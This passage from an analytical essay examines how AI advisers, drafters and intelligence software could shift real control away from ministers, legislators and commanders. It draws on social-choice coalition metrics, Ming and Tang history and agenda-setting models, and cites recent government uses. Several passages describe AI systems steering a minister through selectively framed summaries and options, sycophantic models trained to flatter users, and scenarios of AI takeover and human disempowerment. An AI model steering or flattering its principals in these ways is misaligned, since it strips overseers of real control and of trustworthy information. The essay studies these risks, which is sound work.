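Aghion and Tirole's basic model has one principal, but cabinets, parliaments and boards decide as groups. Moon and Boudreaux's model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

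Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Take a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the membership of those coalitions changes as follows:

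| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The humans' ability to carry a vote without AI members falls most with the first replacement. With two AI members, the three humans still have a majority if they all agree, but if one dissents, neither side can win without AI votes. With three, the AI members can decide everything without the humans, who can no longer decide anything alone. A headcount would show a steady decline from five humans to two, but not how quickly the humans lose the ability to act without AI votes.

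Throughout these changes the committee has exactly ten minimal coalitions of three members each. Only their composition changes, so someone who tracked size alone would notice nothing. They would notice if two humans left and nobody replaced them, because any two of the remaining three members could then decide, and the minimal size would fall from three to two.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, as Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did on paper when it gave SKAI a vote. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. Agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

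The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to govern, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. Having only one minimal coalition is less alarming than it sounds, because a committee that requires unanimity also has just one, made up of all its members. The important questions are who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone outside it can ever decide anything. Lost skills and the cost of removal could also leave a government unable to stop relying on AI, even if no AI system had ever had a vote.

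#### What the count leaves out

Suppose the five members are all human and have to choose one of forty suitable harbours for a naval base. An AI system compares the harbours and gives the committee a shortlist of three, and the members debate and vote. Any three members can still choose any harbour on the list. The committee has the same ten minimal coalitions, all human, as it did before it had the system.

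Yet thirty-seven harbours are now out of reach. Boudreaux calls this kind of influence practically invisible, because the members don't know about the options that the system excluded. In principle, one could correct the count by including all forty harbours. No three humans could secure a harbour that the system had left off the list, so every coalition able to choose it would have to include the system. But someone would need to identify all forty, and the committee acquired the system so that nobody would have to survey them.

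The system has less control over the outcome if the committee's rules let any member add a harbour to the list, because three members who want that harbour can still get it. The system keeps some control, since somebody still has to think of the harbour.

Votes can mislead even without a shortlist. If all five members ask the same system how to vote and follow its advice, a count based on who casts the votes will still find ten human coalitions. Aghion and Tirole's formula applies to each member individually, and a committee of five reliant ministers could leave nine decisions in ten to a system with no seat. The coalition metrics are best at detecting changes in who is allowed to decide. To detect agenda control and reliance, an observer needs to know what the members would have chosen without the system, which brings us back to changing the aim.

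### The faithful adviser

An adviser whose advice is always taken looks like the real ruler. But if a minister has accepted every recommendation from an AI system for ten years, and the system has been honest and competent throughout, has it taken control from her?

A leader who always accepts an AI system's military recommendations still has control if the system works toward her aims. She decides what the army is for, and the system works out how to achieve that. If she wanted something else, the recommendation would change, and so would the outcome. Her control is much like that of a patient who always follows a surgeon's advice but can still decide whether to have the operation. But if the system pursues the national interest as it calculates it, and chooses its summaries and options so that she always arrives at the plan it rates best, the outcome wouldn't change if she wanted something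 else. In that case the system has taken control, even if the country is better defended as a result.

Ten years of accepted recommendations could look the same whether the minister or the AI system has effective control. The difference shows only when the minister wants something that the system recommends against.

The philosopher Adam Bales's distinctions help describe what the minister would have lost. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it. He starts by distinguishing power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. One party's power to do things can grow without anyone else's shrinking. If a researcher cures cancer, for example, she gains wealth and her patients gain years of life. Similarly, an AI system that becomes very good at running supply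 hasn't thereby taken anything from the minister.

Bales then separates three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** others have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for example because they can't get food or form relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

Disenfranchisement is much broader here than in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where the word only means that fewer humans have a part in decisions.

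A system that faithfully pursues the minister's aims need not cause any of the three. If every ministry were instead run by systems that pursued people's good regardless of their wishes, people might be healthy, prosperous and free to live their daily lives as they liked, so they wouldn't be incapacitated. They would still be disenfranchised, because their wishes for their society wouldn't affect what it became. Bales adds that many systems with narrow goals might together produce this result without any of them aiming at it, though he leaves it to others to judge how likely that is.

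Whether the benevolent system also dominates people depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit. The benevolent system also acts for people's benefit, but they haven't agreed to let it steer them, and they could hardly agree if they didn't know it was steering them.

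A harder objection applies even when the system follows the minister's aims. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person can dominate another just by having the power to interfere, so a slave is dominated even by a kind master who never uses that power. On this view, the system may dominate the minister even though every change in her aims changes the outcome, because a change in the system's aims would change it too.

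Bales takes no position on Pettit's view. He thinks AI systems that controlled the economy and the armed forces would plausibly dominate people in this sense, even without exercising their power, but he assumes for his argument that the systems' goals don't include respect for human flourishing. A faithful adviser doesn't fit that assumption, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to one.

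Taken strictly, Pettit's standard would also count against ordinary governments, since every minister depends on generals who could mutiny. But a minister can usually dismiss a general, and a mutinous general needs thousands of other people to go along with him. For the AI system, the question is whether she could replace it, or run the army without it, if it stopped following her. If she could, its faithfulness is one safeguard among several. If she couldn't, whether she has control under Chin and colleagues' definition depends heavily on the word "reliably", because her control rests on the continued good behaviour of something she can neither check nor do without.

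Changing the aim can't detect one kind of influence. A system that writes the minister's summaries every morning may gradually shape what she wants, so that she never asks for anything else, even though she would get it if she did. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Advisers, newspapers and voters have always shaped what ministers want, so influence alone proves little. It would be more worrying if the system became her only source of information and nobody around her had formed their views independently of it.

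Boudreaux tries to guard against something similar when he uses AI. He lays out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him. A minister could do the same by writing down what she wants before she opens the morning summary. After a few years she would at least have a record of how her aims had changed, and could ask somebody who didn't use the system whether the reasons for the changes were good.

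## How advice and drafting can shift control while a human signs

In the second stage of the defence ministry's story, the system drafts the orders and the minister signs them. She may strike out any line, and at first her officers strike out many. Anyone who holds the lagging-indicator view has to explain why they would stop, since nobody has forbidden it. Niu's explanation is that approving a draft takes much less work than checking it, so busy people approve it and the system's proposal becomes the decision.

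### The emperor's red brush

Niu takes this mechanism from Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the office of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He then had to answer the memorials, which were written reports and requests from the provinces, and there were too many for one man. The court therefore created the Grand Secretariat, or Cabinet, whose members read each memorial and attached a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, or write a different one. According to the official Ming history, which Niu quotes, the final decision was the emperor's, and yet "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

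Suppose the minister receives thirty draft orders a day. Signing one takes two minutes, but checking one takes two hours because she has to read the reports behind it. In an eight-hour day, she can check only three if she is to sign all thirty. If she finds a mistake, somebody must also rewrite the draft. A draft therefore survives unless she expects its faults to do enough harm to justify the time spent checking and rewriting it. A drafter whose goals differ from hers can use this to shape the orders, as long as she expects the harm to stay below that level.

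Fear of blame also pushes officials to follow the system. Niu points out that an official who overrides it and gets it wrong bears the whole responsibility for ignoring an advanced tool. If he follows the system and it is wrong, he can point to its good record or to the difficulty of seeing inside it, so he may sign even when he has doubts.

The minister can't rely on how a draft reads to decide where to use her three checks, because language models write fluently whether or not they are correct. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, observes that how plausible their text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is. Ascher also shows that some claims are harder to check than others. A government lawyer can easily decide whether a proposed rule fits the holding of one case, but would find it much harder to confirm that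 the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. Ascher thinks agencies shouldn't use a model's output at all when checking it takes as much effort as doing the analysis.

The Ming record also allows a less gloomy reading. The secretaries had every reason to propose what they thought the emperor wanted, because he could ruin them. In 1548 the Jiajing emperor had Xia Yan, his former chief grand secretary, executed. An emperor whose secretaries guessed well could approve every slip and still be in charge.

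A later emperor, Wanli, quarrelled with his officials over which of his sons should succeed him. For years he left memorials unanswered and posts unfilled, and nobody could force him to act. But withholding his approval did not get him the heir he preferred, and in 1601 he gave way and named his eldest son.

### The deer and the horse

Niu's other main case is older and concerns what advisers are willing to tell a ruler. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to seize power and needed to know which officials would resist. He presented a deer to the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that the officials were terrified of him.

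The emperor could see the deer, so Zhao Gao can't have hoped to deceive him about it. But the officials learned that contradicting the chancellor was dangerous. When the next question was about a revolt in a distant province, which the emperor couldn't see, they would have good reason to repeat whatever Zhao Gao told him.

Niu compares this with a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that score well. Niu likens the reward model to the chancellor and the language model to the frightened official. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Niu cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which language models went along with users' stated views even when those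 views were wrong.

Models have changed a good deal since 2023. Ascher still lists sycophancy among their general traits, but adds that one of Anthropic's Claude models, when told to be candid, generally declines to make plainly wrong legal arguments. Ascher also describes a slower version of the problem in which, over a long conversation, a model comes to treat a user's premises as settled and builds on them.

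The comparison is limited because Zhao Gao's officials flattered him to the emperor's detriment, whereas a sycophantic model flatters its user. If the minister decides to move two brigades to the south coast, the model will draft the plan and supply reasons for it. The draft changes when her aim does, so the model isn't steering her. But it may not mention that the southern ports can't unload enough fuel. If the move then fails, she has lost some control without any AI gaining it.

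Often, someone other than the minister will write the prompts. A staff officer who wants the brigades to stay in the north can ask for an assessment of "the risks of weakening the northern border" and send her the result as the system's analysis. Ascher warns that officials under pressure may, consciously or not, lead a model to the conclusion they prefer. The officer then gains influence over the minister, helped by the system's apparent neutrality.

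### What happens when the minister says no

Niu's mechanism works because the minister doesn't check the draft. But a minister who reads every word can also lose out to the drafter if she has nothing better to replace it with. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this problem in 1978. It was designed for local budgets that officials propose and voters can only accept or reject, with a default sum taking effect if they reject the proposal.

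Suppose the ministry needs an order setting how many days of fuel the army must keep in reserve. The minister's ideal is 50 days, because a larger reserve would take money from training. The drafter's ideal is 90. If the minister rejects the draft, the existing order stays in force as the fallback. She judges any number by its distance from 50 and accepts a draft that is no worse for her than the fallback.

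If the existing order requires 40 days, it is ten days from her ideal. She will accept anything from 40 to 60, so the drafter proposes 60 and gets it. If the existing order requires only 10 days, it is forty days from her ideal. She will accept anything from 10 to 90, and the drafter gets exactly what it wants. For any fallback up to 50, the result is:

result = the smaller of 90 and (100 − fallback)

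| Fallback (days) | Drafts the minister accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 25 | 25 to 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |

When the fallback is between 10 and 50 days, each day taken off it moves the result one day closer to the drafter's ideal. The minister gains nothing from the new order in this range. For example, a reserve of 90 days is as far from what she wanted as the old reserve of 10.

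The ministry's own staff affect the fallback. While it still has officers who can write such an order, the minister can reject the system's draft and ask them for another. They would aim for 50 days but might work slowly and miss a few details, so suppose their version is worth as much to her as a reserve of 45 days. The system can then get at most 55. Once those officers have left, rejecting the draft means keeping the old order of 10 days, and the system can get 90. Losing a few officers has moved the result by 35 days, though the minister's preference, the law and the system haven't changed.

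She signs in both cases, so a count of her refusals would show no difference. Nobody has deceived her either. She knows 90 is too many and signs because the alternative is at least as bad.

The model assumes that the minister can't amend the draft. If the draft is a single number, she can cross out 90 and write 50. Amending a three-hundred-page regulation is harder because its figures depend on one another, so somebody has to understand the other pages before changing one. The people who could do that are mostly those who could have written the regulation, so when they leave, the minister loses both the alternative draft and the ability to amend this one.

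It also assumes that the drafter has an aim of its own and knows how far it can push. An AI system may have no such aim, but its drafts can still lean consistently in one direction because of its training data or instructions from the company that built it or the official who set it up. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model produces. If the system's drafts lean towards 50, the minister gets 50 however bad her fallback is. A ministry without drafting staff can therefore work well for years, until the supplier replaces the model with one that leans another way.

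If a system proposes 90 every time, without any strategy, the minister rejects it when her fallback is 45 and accepts it when her fallback is 10. A testable prediction is that she would override fewer drafts after the staff cuts, even though the drafts were no better than before.

A second AI system could replace some of the lost staff. If the minister could reject the first system's proposal and get a proposal of 60 from the second, the first couldn't get her to approve more than 60. This protects her only if the two systems favor different outcomes, and they may not if they were trained on much the same text.

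### Drafting in governments now

The United States Department of Transportation planned to use AI to draft regulations while it was losing its human drafters. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to use Google's Gemini. A presenter had told more than a hundred employees the month before that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, according to one person who attended. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He said "We want good enough," and he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in thirty days.

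As one employee understood this plan, the staff would proofread. At the demonstration, Gemini's sample document appeared to be missing the text of the regulation itself.

By then the department had seen a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, about 7 per cent, since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys. That probably makes writing or rewriting a rule by hand slower. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fallback got worse as Gemini was introduced. This doesn't show that Gemini decides anything. ProPublica could report only one rule that Gemini had helped to draft, an unpublished one for the Federal Aviation Administration. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

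An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, so outsiders can catch mistakes that its staff missed. But Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a rule. An official could in principle read one system's account of the objections and then sign a rule that another system drafted.

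Such an account is hard to check without rereading the comments, which removes most of the saving. Ascher suggests running the tools on past consultations that officials have already analysed. The British government ran a similar test of Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes and is part of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants launched in January 2025. The government reported that in Consult's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did by hand. This is good evidence about that consultation, but the comparison was possible because Scotland still had officials who could do the work themselves.

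In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help draft and amend legislation with AI, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. The AI system is also supposed to track the effects of existing laws and suggest changes. If ministers mostly accept its suggestions, it will influence which laws they consider as well as how those laws are worded.

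#### Who gains from the drafts

An AI drafter may not take control from the people at the top. In *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that the technology serves whoever deploys it. Their main example is the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. DOGE intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. According to Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, DOGE expected AI to save "93% of Man Hours". Sanders and Schneier describe the AI in such projects as an agent of people with a partisan agenda.

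On this account, control moves from civil servants, who could once delay a policy or warn against it, to political leaders, who no longer need civil servants to write it. The leaders set the aim, and a leader with the opposite aim could have used the same tool to strengthen the rules. This counts against the idea that the drafter controls the policy.

But the leaders have much more control over how many rules are abolished than over which ones. An official who spent an hour reading each of a hundred thousand rules would need about fifty working years. To save that much labour, DOGE's leaders would have to let the tool make most of the list. That would suit leaders who wanted fewer rules and didn't mind which. A leader who wanted to cut paperwork but keep railway safety rules would depend on the tool to tell the two apart.

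#### When somebody has to check

Members of the United States House of Representatives and their staff increasingly ask chatbots to write bills, which skilled lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel still review. Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) reports that Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. They said the lawyers have to spend much more time reviewing and rewriting because of these drafts. One person who has advised the staff said that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. Only that one unnamed adviser makes this claim, but Niu would expect people to stop checking in such a situation, and the lawyers have not stopped.

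They do so because checking is their job and they know how to write a bill without the draft. They also have more to check, as requests to the office were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. AI may not account for all the increase, but unless the House hires more lawyers, each draft will probably get less of their attention. Babel, a Ukrainian news site that also covered Politico's report, says neither chamber is confirmed to have voted on a bill that AI wrote entirely.

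Some of the mistakes are policy choices. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, thinks AI can't determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Those options help different people. A tax deduction is worth nothing to someone who owes no tax. A member who asks for a bill to make childcare cheaper and accepts a draft that uses a deduction has let the drafter decide that the poorest families get nothing.

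A lawyer can correct this if the member knows what she wants. But Engadget also reports that congressional staff no longer have to learn an issue as deeply when AI writes the proposal, and Babel reports that the people who bring in these drafts often can't explain what result they hope for. The legislative lawyers can fix a wrong citation, but they have no authority to decide what a draft should achieve. Here the staff have weakened the ability to set goals, which is the first requirement for control, before anyone approves or rejects a text.

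Congress requires humans to do the final review of legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to the Washington Post didn't know the rules on AI, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT as Congress Ramps Up AI Use*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted an amendment to a defence bill with a summary whose first line included the words "Claude responded:". Luna later said that her staff had used AI to correct a draft and hadn't edited the result, Realtid reports. The words didn't change the amendment itself, but anybody who had read the first line of the summary would have seen them.

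### What override rates show

If a system's advice had in practice become the decision, we would expect officials to rarely depart from it. The longest records of how often they do come from older tools that produced scores or categories. In 2014 Poland's job centres began to use a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

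The low Polish override rate may reflect deference, but it could also come from good advice, as could the minister's rare refusals. The rate would be the same whether clerks studied every case and disagreed with the computer in one of every hundred, or studied one case in fifty and disagreed with half of those. Clerks who disliked a profile could also have changed the answers they typed into the computer, which a count of overrides would not include.

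American judges have departed from computer scores much more freely. Virginia gives judges scores estimating how likely some convicted people are to reoffend. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, Stevenson found that decisions changed when the state made risk scores compulsory, but that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

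The high override rate is strong evidence that the judges kept control of their sentences, but weaker evidence that they sentenced well. They may not have done so, at least by the standard of preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending in Virginia, and they attributed this partly to the judges' discretion.

Niu's account can explain some of the difference between the clerks and the judges. A judge has heard the case and was sentencing people long before she was given scores, so she already has a decision of her own if she ignores the score. A clerk in a busy job centre may have had only a few minutes and the computer's questions on which to base a decision. But the two groups worked in different countries on different problems, and judges are much harder to fire, so the comparison is limited evidence for this explanation.

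Officials don't seem to defer to advice more because it comes from a computer. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments, the last with Dutch civil servants, in which participants received a prediction along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. Niu's mechanism mostly survives this result, because the Ming secretaries were human, checking a draft takes a lot of work whoever wrote it, and the participants didn't have twenty-nine other cases waiting.

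Ascher also argues in AI's favour that senior officials have always had to rely on fallible subordinates and find ways to supervise them. But a minister who distrusts one subordinate can usually ask another, which she can't do if the system has replaced them all.

#### Drafts leave a worse record

Override rates are harder to calculate for drafts than for scores. A clerk either changes a profile or leaves it alone, but an official reviewing a three-hundred-page regulation might correct two hundred commas without affecting the policy, or reverse the policy by changing one number. Counting edits would make an official who corrected commas look much more independent than one who reversed the policy.

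American agencies may not keep the AI drafts that officials reject. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that the National Archives has told agencies to retain AI material they rely on in making decisions, but not material for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. If an official rejects an AI draft and writes her own, her agency could reasonably treat the draft as an unused result and delete it. The surviving records would then contain the accepted drafts but few rejected ones, which would make officials look more deferential to AI than they were.

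The public usually can't tell which rules began as AI drafts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected. Someone who wants to challenge a rule because a machine made the policy choices therefore can't know which rule to pick. American courts also start by presuming that officials have done their work properly. Dooling thinks this presumption was tolerable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules, an assumption that the use of contractors had already weakened.

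### Niu's test on ten democracies

Niu instead looks for traces of the mechanism in public data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu checks whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and controversies, has any entry for a country in a given year. Niu then compares this with the country's previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how extensively a government provides its services online. Niu reasons that a highly digital administration absorbs failures internally, so fewer reach the public.

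The main estimate uses 80 observations to compare each country with itself over time, allowing for a steady trend across the years. The coefficient on the index is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. Since the index runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident. But the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. With ten countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the same rise runs from a fall of about 21 points to an increase of about 1.

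A second version of the test can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years but not in others. It also finds a negative association, significant at the 5 per cent level but based on 48 observations. For the number of incidents per million people, there is no clear effect (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). This last estimate is difficult to interpret because Niu describes it as covering only cases in which the database recorded an incident, but the results list all 80 observations for it.

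Niu takes the pattern to mean that digital administrations may record fewer failures without being safer, but accepts that the data can't show whether they are safer, because an administration would have a clean record whether it prevented failures or hid them.

Niu doubts the comforting explanation because of two scandals in highly digital states. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, left welfare recipients to disprove debts calculated by a computer. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspected fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Officers could review individual files, but Niu reports that in practice a high-risk label was impossible to overcome. In both countries, harm built up for years before it became a national issue. These cases show that a record without scandals can hide serious failures, but we can't tell from them how often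 this happens, since we know about them only because they became scandals.

Even a much larger and more precise study of this kind wouldn't measure control. A government scores well on the Online Service Index by letting people renew their passports online, whether or not AI drafts anything for its ministers. The incident database includes the failures of private companies, and an entry can concern a car or chatbot unrelated to government. The index score and the incident count might not change even if a state lost every official able to write a regulation.

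A more direct test follows from Romer and Rosenthal's model. Departments lose their drafting staff at different times and to different degrees. If they kept the drafts they rejected, a researcher could see whether officials accepted more of the system's proposals after those staff left, and whether the proposals had improved enough to explain the increase.

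## How intelligence and logistics can shift control while a human commands

A commander who writes every order herself still depends on other people to tell her what is happening and to provide the supplies to carry out her orders. In the defence ministry's story, an AI system takes over intelligence work when it begins to summarise reports, and logistics when it begins to run the depots. The commander keeps her right to command, but intelligence affects which orders she thinks of giving, and logistics affects which of them can succeed.

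### The emperor's messengers

Niu traces the intelligence problem back to Tang China. After An Lushan's rebellion of 755 to 763, the emperors needed to get military orders to regional commanders quickly. The civil bureaucracy was thorough but slow, so they used eunuchs from the inner court as messengers. Over time these men, the commissioners for privy affairs, gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They could sometimes influence a decision this way without forging anything. If a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign, it played no part in his decision, even if he later read every word.

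When Ming secretaries drafted replies for their emperor, he could check the drafts, however long that took. But when a report was late, he could read every paper on his desk carefully and still not know what was missing.

The Tang eunuchs relied on more than paperwork. In 796 Emperor Dezong formally put eunuchs in command of the main palace army. When Emperor Wenzong and several officials planned to kill the leading eunuchs in 835, the eunuchs' soldiers killed the officials instead. Control over reports gave the eunuchs influence, but formal military command made that influence very hard to take back. The Tang case therefore gives the threshold view some support that Niu's account leaves out.

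Niu compares the commissioners to the software that finds documents for a language model. This software turns each document and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It passes the model only the few documents whose lists are closest to the question's, and the model writes its answer from them.

Suppose 400 reports arrive overnight and the minister asks where a neighbouring country is massing its troops. The software picks ten reports and answers from those. In one of the 400, a customs officer notes that the neighbour has stopped exporting diesel. The software might rank that report fortieth because it doesn't mention troops, although an experienced analyst might have read it first. The minister gets a fluent answer that doesn't mention the other 390 reports.

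Unlike the eunuchs, the software may have no interests of its own, and the minister can ask it again in different words. But she first has to suspect that something is missing. Niu thinks a ruler keeps real control only if somebody can inspect what the software left out and why. The ministry could at least list the rejected reports and have an analyst read a random sample each week.

### From the sensor to the commander

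Military software can affect a report at many points before a commander sees it. Suppose a drone photographs a truck under a camouflage net that might be a missile launcher. In a simplified version of the process, software could do the following:

| Step | What the software does | Effect on the commander's view |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sends the drone over one valley rather than another | Omits the other valley |
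| Detection | Marks objects that score above a set level of confidence | Omits objects below that level |
| Identification | Combines the picture with radio signals and labels the truck a launcher | Omits other explanations |
| Priority | Puts the truck third on a list of eighty | Ranks |
| Options | Suggests an air strike, a missile strike or further observation | Ranks and omits |
| Deadline | Estimates that the truck will leave in twelve minutes | Sets the time allowed |

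The commander then approves or refuses a strike. She may be the only person in the process with the legal right to order one, but by then the software has made six choices that affect her decision.

In the detection step, suppose the drone's pictures contain 50 real launchers. With a strict confidence level, the software marks 30 of them and 5 harmless trucks, so the commander's map shows 35 marks. With a looser level, it marks 45 launchers and 60 harmless trucks, so the map shows 105. The first map looks much cleaner but omits 20 launchers. The engineer who set the level has decided how much risk of surprise the commander will run, and the commander may not know that anyone made this choice.

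The deadline determines whether she can check the rest. She can send a patrol to look at the truck if it will stay for an hour, but if it will leave in twelve minutes, she has to trust the label or let the truck go. The estimate may be accurate, in which case the enemy has set the deadline and the software has only reported it. But an estimate that is too short limits her choices just as a real emergency would.

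In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men aboard. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. They also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had the authority to hold their fire, but the system's classification and the short time to decide gave them little reason to do so.

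In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) divide military AI into five levels, from systems that gather data and make recommendations to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. They think human judgment begins to narrow at the second level, where the AI ranks options by priority, because the ranking affects how people see a situation before they deliberate. They say early uses of AI in intelligence and surveillance have already demonstrated this effect, but they cite no study of it. The mechanism is plausible, but the lack of a cited study leaves the size of the effect unclear.

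Ranking can also give a commander more control. Suppose she has time to examine 20 of 100 alerts, and 5 of the 100 matter. If she picks at random, she will find one of the five on average. A good ranking shows her all five. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence in software made by the American company Palantir. This helped its forces locate Russian troops and strike them at long range during the liberation of Kherson, which its commanders already wanted to do. A ranking takes control from a commander when it serves an aim other than hers and she cannot reach the alerts it puts at the bottom.

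### What American forces use

Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to label drone footage. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes Maven as a command-and-control platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. It was already the American military's main AI system in March 2026, when American forces carried out thousands of strikes on Iran within three weeks. In a letter of 9 March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced that Maven would become a program of record by the end of September, which gives it stable long-term funding. He wanted to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's strategy.

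Palantir says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The military likewise says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both statements concern what happens after the software has identified possible targets, so they can be true even if the software determines, without anyone's approval, which trucks appear on the list of possible targets.

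Even 2,000 strikes in three weeks would average about four an hour, day and night. Many officers share that work, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but it does suggest why the Pentagon wants software to do the sorting.

Pentagon staff can also use commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. These models can search, summarise and draft without approval, but their output binds nobody until a person acts on it. The Pentagon's own policy increasingly determines what else it may use such models for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that accepts this provision can't require a human to approve a particular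 kind of action if the law doesn't.

American policy doesn't require a human to approve every action either. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) explains that the policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording covers everything from decision aids to autonomous weapons, and it leaves commanders a great deal of discretion. The appropriate level may be a decision to switch on a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, or an hour of discussion among lawyers before an air strike on a house.

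### How people judge what the system shows them

Kahn thinks putting a human in front of a machine gives people a false sense of security. The human may rely on the system even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. But Kahn doesn't conclude that humans should take back every task. When an F/A-18 fighter takes off from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick because the flight computer does the job more reliably. Under the flight manual, he is supposed to stay out of the loop while closely monitoring the launch.

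The pilot loses no control that he would want to keep. He wants to clear the deck safely, as does everyone else involved, and he takes the stick again a few seconds later. A commander with a target list is in a different position because part of her job is to decide the aim. She may want to spare a bridge that her army will need next month, and the software can account for that only if someone has entered that information.

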